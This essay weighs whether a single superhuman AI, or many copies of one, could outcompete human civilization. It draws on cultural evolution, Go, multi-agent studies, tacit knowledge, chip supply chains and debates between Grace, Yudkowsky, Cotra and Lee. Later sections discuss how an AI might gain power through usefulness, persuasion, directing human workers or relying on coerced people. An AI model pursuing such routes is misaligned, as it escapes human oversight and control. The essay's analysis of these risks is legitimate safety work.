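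Selecting good work is harder when all the judges have the same weaknesses. Suppose three models check a solution and each overlooks one mistake in five. All three will miss the same mistake 0.8% of the time if their weaknesses are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model and always overlook the same things. In Zhuang's experiment, a mixed group of models improved faster and further than more uniform groups.

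People differ in upbringing and experience, so a human society naturally has some variety. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model has to create it, as OpenAI did by encouraging its groups to try different approaches.

### Copying without loss

AI agents can pass on skills by copying files, which gives them a large advantage over people. In Henrich's equation, maintaining a hard skill takes thousands of people because they copy it imperfectly. A program works as well for its thousandth user as for its author, so one surviving copy is enough to preserve the skill it encodes. Copying a model's weights transfers everything the model has learned, including skills it could not explain.

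The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when an epidemic killed the people who knew how to build it. AI systems don't have to lose expertise this way, because a company can completely restore a model from a backup.

Notes are less reliable than code or weights because each reader has to interpret them. But exact copying also preserves mistakes and produces nothing new, so a population of perfect copiers would still face Rogers' paradox when conditions changed. The Minecraft system makes mistakes less likely to persist by recording how often each shared program succeeds and fails, and by letting the program's author revise or withdraw it.

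### What happened to Go

People and machines can also learn from each other, as they have in the board game Go. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had trained on human games. Later programs learned by playing against themselves, without human examples, and people now use such programs as tutors.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly by comparing the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. Players had changed the openings much more in the early twentieth century, without computers.

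People and self-taught programs also tend to choose similar openings. Merton would probably have said that any capable player could find the good openings, and that people had already found many of them over centuries of play.

AI did not reduce the variety of openings either. Variety was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately afterwards. Variety had been higher when players formed many small communities than after those communities merged into a few large ones, which fits the experiments on partly connected groups.

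Beheim cites research showing that people played better and more original Go moves after AI tutors became available. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, reached a rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of beating it. A program can therefore surpass almost 2,000 years of human play without learning from any of it, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero improved over many rounds by playing against itself rather than by belonging to a society.

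### Would a society of agents do better than one?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that further gains will come from societies of agents, and that the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They begin with history, arguing that language let people accumulate knowledge that nobody had to work out alone, and that writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could help run a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the economy.

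Evans and colleagues see something similar inside AI models. Some models that reason in writing before they answer produce a kind of debate, with questions and corrections from several viewpoints. Training that rewards only accuracy increases this behaviour, and deliberately encouraging it makes answers more accurate. Evans and colleagues expect agents to extend the process by copying themselves, giving the copies different tasks and combining the results. They think billions of agents will need institutions like courts and markets, with defined roles that any suitable agent can fill.

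A sceptic could answer that a debate inside one model is evidence of what a single mind can do. Human history may also be a poor guide to AI, because people need societies partly to overcome the limits of small brains and short lives, and machines may not have those limits.

Teams also tend to use more computing power than single agents, which may explain much of their success. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with the same limit on reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that required several linked steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 setups with equal computing power. At best, a team scored about 81% higher than a single agent. Teams did better when agents could search in parallel, but 39 to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step limited the next. Adding agents tended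 to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks.

Communication between agents loses information too. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gave each agent in a team only part of the information it needed. Pairs performed 15 to 49% worse than a single agent that had all the information, and teams of 50 performed 80 to 100% worse on the harder tasks.

These results come mostly from tasks small enough for one agent to handle. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* also predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of everything it has to read, and no current model could take in 130 billion tokens at once. Very large projects therefore need ways to divide the work and store results, and to that extent Evans and colleagues are probably right. But the agents don't have to be independent, because thousands of copies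 of one model with shared files and a common goal could get many of the benefits of a society, although they would also share the model's mistakes.

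## Could one superhuman mind outcompete a civilization?

The usual argument is that people rule because they are smarter than other species, so even a single machine smarter than people would rule them. The argument doesn't depend on having thousands of copies of the machine, which might work like a society. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is existential risk, which includes human extinction), replies that the argument is wrong about where human power comes from. If she is right, a machine could reason better than every person and still be much weaker than a civilization.

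### Why a cleverer mind might add little

Her objection has four steps:

1. People are powerful mainly because they share discoveries, save them up over generations and coordinate with one another. What one mind can work out alone counts for little.
2. Each person therefore adds almost nothing to the common stock of technology. People live well because their work buys them a small share of that stock.
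3. A mind twice as clever as any person would also add almost nothing. It could buy a larger share of existing technology, but its technology would not be twice as good.
4. We should therefore expect achievements on the scale of a society only from a system that is itself on the scale of a society.

To support the first step, Grace compares two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average twenty-first-century American who can order drinks from across the oceans. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them produced much of what Bob has. Bob also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. Even today, geniuses live much as other people do.

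The example is consistent with the evidence from stranded explorers, and it makes individual cleverness a poor explanation of Bob's life. It is weaker evidence about machines because Alice has a human mind, so we can't tell from her how a mind far outside the human range would manage, in the Stone Age or now.

The third step relies on a comparison with the Manhattan Project. By Grace's figures, the project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She thinks that without a few individuals it might have taken twice as much work, but that these were more likely to be organisers than scientists. She argues that if it takes a hundred thousand people to make a new weapon, we should not expect something slightly smarter than one person to make a better one alone.

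Most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, so the headcount overstates how much thinking the project needed. A machine would not have to outthink a hundred thousand people to design a bomb, but someone would still have to build and run the plants.

Grace also recognises an exception. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, a whole society of mathematicians can't solve it either. The first machine that can would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would outperform all of humanity on that problem. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 seem to be an example, since most of them came from a single agent.

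She also concedes that her objection may not change the outcome much. If power comes from absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with others, AI systems may well be better than people at both, which would put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument implies. But this is only her best guess, and she points out that people also inherit information through habits, customs and objects. The owner of a factory, for example, benefits from what its builders knew, even if nobody wrote it down.

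### Is civilization the real problem-solver?

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published a broader version of the objection. He argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one until machines far surpass people. Chollet wrote that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. In his view, civilization as a whole solves the hard problems, and creating superhuman AI will be one of them. He concluded that such an AI could not design its successor alone, just as no one person could have designed it.

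Chollet added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to his essay, agrees that people who changed history typically needed more than intelligence, but still supports those who worry about deploying technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human geniuses reveal little about the limits of minds, because people are so alike. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. He concludes that complex abilities must be nearly universal in a species, so Einstein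 had no major mental machinery that other people lack.

Grace suspects the human range is wider than this suggests. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between random and amateur play may be from 400 to 2,800. But AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best Go players shows that a wide human range does not mean people are near the top.

Yudkowsky also uses AlphaGo Zero to argue against the premise that no single system can get much further on a problem than a civilization that has worked hard on it. The program taught itself to surpass human players in three days. He notes that human civilization also had to teach itself, without outside help, and asks what makes designing an AI so different from playing Go.

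One difference is that a Go program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. AI researchers also work on computers, but they have to wait for experiments that take time and chips. Yudkowsky allows for this when he guesses that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster. That would be right if researchers now spent about 2% of their time on things that faster thought can't shorten. If the share were 10%, progress would be less than ten times faster, and if it were half, less than twice as fast.

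Yudkowsky's other example is the chess match Kasparov versus the World. The champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. However, the match is a poor model of a civilization. The team had to agree on one move at a time, so its members could not each take on a different job, as the specialists who make a pencil do. Kasparov had also learned from the same chess culture as his opponents.

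Chollet's evidence does not support the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky's examples refute the rule that one system cannot beat a civilization, but they all come from games, where winning does not require a laboratory, a workforce or permission.

### Could a better mind build a better culture?

Someone who accepts that culture made humans powerful can still credit intelligence, because only a species with unusual minds could have built such a culture. A better mind might then build a better culture. Yudkowsky raises a related question about Chollet's argument: why does it not also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings?

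The experiments with apes raised by humans support the first half of this reply. But the long wait for cities and science shows that the right kind of mind produced results very slowly on its own. The reply does not refute Grace, who accepts that intelligence helps, and it does not establish how long a better mind would need to build a better culture.

AI developers may already have used up the advantage that set humans apart. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks humans leapt ahead when learning began to accumulate across generations. Before that, most of what an animal had learned died with it. Training an AI is more like one long lifetime, so there is no comparable loss of learning that a small change could prevent. If Pope is right, our ancestors' leap is no reason to expect a similar one from AI.

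*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account misleading about evolutionary history. The experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees also suggest that the break was less sharp than he describes, because animals pass on some of what they learn. AI agents still lose some of what they learn because they don't save everything they work out. Better ways of saving it could make AI systems more capable, though nobody knows by how much.

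### An inheritance that everyone shares

Language models learn from much of what people have written, so AI systems start with knowledge that Alice lacked. Grace sums up what human-level intelligence achieves without culture as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes", and a model trained on the internet is far past that point.

Inherited knowledge gives an AI a lead only over people who lack it. A human competitor can read the same books and also has tools, colleagues and a legal system. Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the best tools of their time, including AI. An AI agent making art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022.

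The model does have one real advantage, which is that it combines knowledge otherwise spread among many specialists.

*Limits to Learning* argues that intelligence is fundamentally limited by data, whatever it runs on. If this means data from people, AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, because it used no human games. If it includes data a system produces for itself, the limit depends on how quickly the system can run useful experiments. Such experiments are fast for games and proofs but slow for most medicine and farming.

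### Science without a teacher

Humanity had no older civilization to learn from, yet it developed mathematics and science. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that a capable enough AI could also go far beyond what anyone had taught it. (Some AI researchers use "sharp left turn" for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities, like the one they think our ancestors made.)

Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite having received no new data. In his view, people make this kind of progress by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on those without limit.

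Selection is the hardest of the three for AI, because no program can reliably check ideas outside fields like mathematics. People judge ideas partly by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice. He argues that scientists need discernment as well as evidence, because they need good hunches to know which experiments are worth running. Some of the evidence may already be in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

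When Byrnes wrote this, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself, and he did not think any public model had all three ingredients to a significant degree. AI has since proved several famous conjectures, but its best results still come from fields where a computer can check them, so they do not show that it has good discernment elsewhere.

The history of science shows that minds can build a civilization without a teacher, but doing so took a great many minds tens of thousands of years. That history is not evidence that one mind could do it, or do it fast. The mathematicians in the building also had years of schooling and could check one another's work.

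### One system the size of a society

Yudkowsky does not see why it matters whether an AI is an individual. He writes that, to an outsider, a hundred agents are equivalent to one if they pursue goals in the same coherent way. Grace's fourth step allows for this, because she expects society-scale results from a society-scale system. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on how many copies would run and how fast.

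In AI 2027, a scenario of future AI development, one company has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher in October 2027, each thinking 57 times faster than a person. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, calculates that they would do about 1.6 million person-years of research in that month. If the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people three years, these copies could do as many person-years of thinking in less than six days.

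These figures come from a scenario, and real projects have been much smaller. If all 10,000 agents in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have run for a combined total of about 100 years. Person-years of thought also do not simply add up, because copies of one model share its blind spots and agents lose information when they communicate.

But a takeover might not require such a large population. Byrnes doubts that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, but he thinks that after some future change of approach, dozens or hundreds of person-years of research might be enough to get from the first useful system to a superintelligent one. He states this as an opinion and doesn't argue for it there.

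We may also already have some experience of superhuman systems. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says that greater-than-human intelligences are "all around us" and advance science in ways that individuals can't. Grace points out that corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any one person, but people have so far kept the resulting problems under control. She notes that this may be because corporations consist of people, who can object or leave. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company made of AI copies would lack that safeguard.

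### When numbers do not help

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in response to Grace that only a lack of enough thought keeps some enormous powers out of reach. He cited ribosomes, the tiny machines in cells that build proteins, as evidence. He added that people can't combine into superintelligent corporations. If he is right, a better mind could do things that no number of ordinary minds could.

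A simple calculation shows when one mind could plausibly outcompete many. Suppose a discovery takes 12 correct steps, and a person gets each step right one time in ten while a better mind gets it right half the time. If nobody can tell whether any step is right until all 12 are in place, a person succeeds about once in a trillion attempts and the better mind about once in 4,100. A thousand specialists would need about a billion attempts each. But if both the person and the better mind can recognise and keep each correct step, the person needs only about 120 attempts at single steps, compared with about 24 for the better mind.

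The better mind's advantage is therefore about 240 million to one in the first case and five to one in the second. Cumulative culture works like the second case because it saves partial successes. Extraordinary intelligence should matter most where partial progress is hard to recognise, as it may be in some areas of mathematics.

Ribosomes are a poor example of this because evolution produced them without thought, by keeping small improvements over an immense time. They show that such machines are possible, but not that a mind could design one without long experimentation. Protein structure is a better test. In 2017 Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman AI might solve how proteins fold. By 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, which biologists had not managed by reasoning, however many worked on it.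 But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades mapping, so it also depended on the work of a civilization.

In some tasks there is also little room to do better than people. Grace mentions noughts and crosses, which nobody can win more often than a good human player, and forks, which are already about as useful as they can be. Chaos also limits weather forecasts, however clever the forecaster. She expects much more room for improvement where human methods are very inefficient, as with mental arithmetic before calculators.

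### Henrich's equation with almost no copying loss

Henrich wrote his equation about people, so extending it to AI, which he did not do, is only an illustration. The equation gives the change in average skill per generation as −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where α is the copying loss, β is the spread of results and *N* is the number of learners. For a single learner, ln *N* is zero, so skill improves only if α is less than 0.577β.

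Human learners lose far too much for that, but an AI can copy a program or a model's weights exactly. If α is zero and new versions still vary, even a single line of successors improves. *N* can also stand for attempts rather than individuals. One mind that tries 1,000 variations and keeps the best makes the same progress as 1,000 learners whose best result everyone copies. With β set to 1, the equation gives:

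| | Copying loss (α) | Learners or attempts (*N*) | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human line of descent | 9 | 1 | −8.4 |
| 10,000 people | 9 | 10,000 | +0.8 |
| Eight billion people | 9 | 8,000,000,000 | +14.4 |
| One AI line, one attempt per generation | 0 | 1 | +0.6 |
| One AI line, 1,000 attempts per generation | 0 | 1,000 | +7.5 |

In the equation, a single AI line with no copying loss improves almost as fast per generation as 10,000 people. This can't settle whether one AI could outcompete a civilization, partly because nobody has measured α or β for AI systems. If exact copying also removed all variation, β would be zero and nothing would improve. The equation also assumes that learners can tell which result is best.

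The length of a generation matters just as much. Eight billion people gain about 25 times as much per generation as the AI line that makes one attempt. If a human generation lasts 25 years and an AI generation lasts one day, the AI line matches one human generation's gain in less than a month. If each AI version has to wait a year for a field trial, matching that gain takes 25 years. The equation also describes only one skill at a time, whereas a civilization has millions of skills, along with land, machines and armies.

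### Intelligence is not the same as power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. They point out that human power grew through knowledge and tools rather than better brains. On this view, an AI system can become more capable without becoming more powerful, and people can limit its power by controlling what it can access.

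Grace similarly argues that a person's power depends on having a job, money, legal rights and people who listen, and that an AI may have none of these. Its owners would usually receive the money from its work, and they may avoid giving it important jobs if they can't tell what it values. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is far too small an advantage to take over a country. She also notes that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being more intelligent.

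The earnings figures measure differences between people, so they may not apply to much larger gaps in ability. The elephant example is even weaker evidence, since elephants have no use for gnats. But the basic distinction is sound. Anyone who thinks a superhuman AI would take over has to explain how it would get from good ideas to control over people and resources, a step the usual argument leaves out.

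An AI could gain power by being useful. Agents need accounts, software tools and some freedom to act before they can do much work, so their owners have good commercial reasons to grant all three. An AI might also gain access by persuasion. Grace imagines systems that can't vote or own property but argue so movingly that people are always at risk of handing them power. Because intelligence and power are distinct, people have a reason to control AIs' access carefully, but they may not do so.

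### Which machines does the cultural evidence apply to?

The two sides often have different machines in mind, and the evidence about human culture applies to them very differently.

Grace most directly addresses the case of a system that works alone and is somewhat more capable than the best human. The evidence from stranded explorers, the toaster project and the deaths of leading scientists supports her here. Such a system might solve problems that had defeated every mathematician, but it is very unlikely to outcompete a civilization that has the same books, many more people and AI tools of its own.

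Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about a system vastly more capable than people. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises their view that AIs can become much faster and more efficient than human minds. Such an AI would be better than people at AI research, so it could help improve AI further. Grace answers that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, and that technology has long helped improve technology without causing an explosion. The cultural evidence can't settle this disagreement, because it comes only from human minds. It does show what a lone superhuman mind would have to replace, including other people's experiments, practised skills and labour.

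The cultural evidence suggests that a large population of AI copies would have an advantage over humans. Large numbers, accurate copying and shared knowledge made human groups powerful, and AI copies could have all of these while losing much less knowledge between generations. Grace thinks AI systems could probably take over if their combined ability matched that of a million present-day civilizations, but probably not if it only slightly exceeded von Neumann's. She suggests that if AI's share of the world's thinking starts tiny and grows over decades, people will have time to learn how to handle attempts to seize power.

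## Would such a mind first need industry and workers of its own?

An AI system that could outthink everyone would still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going. The systems depend on people for at least five things:

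- **Chips.** A growing population of AI systems needs more chips, which means mines, silicon plants and factories.
- **Power.** People build, fuel and maintain the power stations and the grid.
- **Repair.** Cables, cooling systems and servers fail, and somebody has to replace the parts.
- **Construction.** New chips need new buildings to house them.
- **Legal standing.** An AI system can't own land or sign a contract in its own name, so a person or company has to do it.

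To do all this itself, an AI would also need the skills of the people who do it now, and many of those skills have never been written down.

### What written instructions leave out

People often can't write down their tacit knowledge. For example, the Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it. Science also depends on such skills, and the sociologist Harry Collins found a good example in the early 1970s.

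In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and anyone who had built one before could assemble a simple version in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. There were plenty of articles, and several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but he found nobody who had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Even then, many failed at first and had to go back. Two attempts to learn from somebody who knew all the details but had never built a laser also failed.

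One reason was that a drawing does not show which details matter. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a circuit diagram that showed a heavy capacitor connected to an electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only the diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the longer wire this required stopped the laser from working.

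The experts did not always know what mattered either. One laboratory gave visitors the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, and a team that tried to do this found it impossible. Another team filed its electrodes roughly into shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

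Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The study therefore shows that the published articles were not enough, but it doesn't rule out that better ones could have been. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but one team that used it still began by telephoning its authors.

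Relearning can take much longer when few people are trying. Russian scientists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the result. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blames at least part of the delay on tacit knowledge.

### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a skill can disappear even if the documents describing it survive. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of the lost knowledge.

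American nuclear weapons designers said that a newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, one designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and could not. By 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired.

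Attempts to copy the atomic bomb support the same conclusion. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, and Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain took five, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project.

These times exaggerate the effect of missing skill, because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war, and Britain had far fewer resources than the United States. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed may also have had a motive to stress human judgement, because the need for it was an argument against banning weapons tests. No country in the study stopped developing nuclear weapons for a generation and then started again, so the claim that the skill would fade is an inference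 from how hard it was to copy.

The Soviet Union, France and China also succeeded without much contact with earlier designers, so documents and experiments were enough, given several years and a large organisation. Knowing that the task was possible also helped them.

Missing tacit knowledge would probably delay a superhuman AI rather than stop it. It might have worked out from basic physics that the laser's wire was too long. But where it could not predict which details mattered, it would have to experiment, and that would require equipment and either robots or people to operate it.

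### The firms behind one chip

Advanced chipmaking shows how much human skill an AI would have to replace. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, an AI chip combines processors with stacks of memory, and a shortage of either, or of the packaging that joins them, can limit supply. The website MacroPolo lists some of the companies involved. Cadence and Synopsys supply design software. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips use.

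To print the finest patterns on silicon, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Inside, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 60,000 times a second, turning them into plasma that gives off the light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so ASML and the German company Zeiss developed mirrors with more than 100 layers, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

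ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. The company can increase production only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Those suppliers have suppliers too, so thousands of firms contribute to a single machine in a chip factory. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that advanced chips also depend on many inputs that rarely make the news.

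An AI might not have to copy the whole chain. Some of those 5,100 suppliers are surely easy to replace, and older chips can be made with simpler machines. But older chips do less work for the same electricity, so an AI that used them would need more power stations or have to run fewer copies of itself.

Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost what thousands of workers knew, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

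The laser and weapons cases support Lee's doubts about textbooks, but the teams usually relearned the skills in months or a few years. Restarting a chip factory would be harder because it requires many such skills at once. Cotra's reply depends on AI learning those skills while the experts are still there to teach them.

### How soon could AI do without people?

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to repair its power supply, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and run chip factories. In January 2026 she thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much better at learning new tasks.

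Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He expects robot hands and repairs to be the main obstacles. Around 2020 he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere.

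Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a similar assumption and asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses US government tables that show what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Today, more factories would be little use without more workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could build its own workers and put nearly everything back into growth. Binder calculates that its physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

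This speed applies to an economy that is already automated, and getting there would take longer. Binder estimates that electricity generation would need about four years to double the first time. He also calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. But a robot that broke down after a week, as in one of Lee's examples, would have saved only about $5,000.

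In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which can't yet do much useful work. The supply of precision gears for their joints would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think factories could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 5 to 10 million a year, it would take another three to six years to make 30 million robots, roughly the number of people Cotra thinks AI depends on. The estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production later.

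Many economists expect much slower growth because production depends on its "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and explosive growth might not be noticeable until after 2100. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But that assumes people can change jobs easily. A lorry driver can't quickly replace a chip engineer, and if the remaining tasks are those that depend most on tacit knowledge, retraining could take years.

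*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis for the research group Forethought, also considers a stage in which AI directs human workers. Some readers think its estimates are too cautious. David Manheim, for example, objects that it assumes worker ability follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than average, an AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output far more than estimated. This would work only if the AI could put what the best workers know into instructions.

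### Using the civilization that already exists

An AI would not need to rebuild any of this if people let it use what they have. Thwaites could have bought his toaster, and an AI could buy chips without knowing how to make them.

Trade gives the widest access, since a buyer of a finished product benefits from the knowledge of thousands of firms. But an AI needs something to sell and a person or company to hold the money. Trade can also give access to tacit knowledge, because nearly all the laser laboratories preferred to help people who had something to offer in return.

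An AI working for a company can use the company's accounts, equipment and staff without owning anything, but it loses them if the company switches it off. It needs no legal standing to try to persuade people, though they can refuse, and others can argue against what it wants.

An AI could also direct people's physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss workers with cameras and earpieces who do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people would not put up with it. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if robots did most of the work. An AI that had only read about a job might direct it badly, like the people who knew all the details of the laser but had never built one. It could improve by watching what happened when workers followed its instructions.

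All four routes depend on what people allow. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Businesses might therefore choose AI systems with limited independence even if more independent ones could do more.

However, people already give AI a lot of access because it is profitable. ASML bought about 11% of the French AI company Mistral in 2025. Dassen, ASML's finance chief, writes in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that Mistral's model helps with software coding and so plays a "pivotal role" in developing ASML's systems. This means AI is helping to improve the machines that make its chips. Binder adds that restraint is difficult under competition, because a country that banned robot workers would fall behind one that allowed them.

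People can still withdraw access. Binder notes that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, because of the model's hacking abilities. Restrictions like this will become more expensive as more businesses come to rely on AI.

Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves, but that they might take control of the world while still needing people for physical work. She wants researchers to track how many people AI depends on. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced people could keep the systems running against everyone else's wishes.
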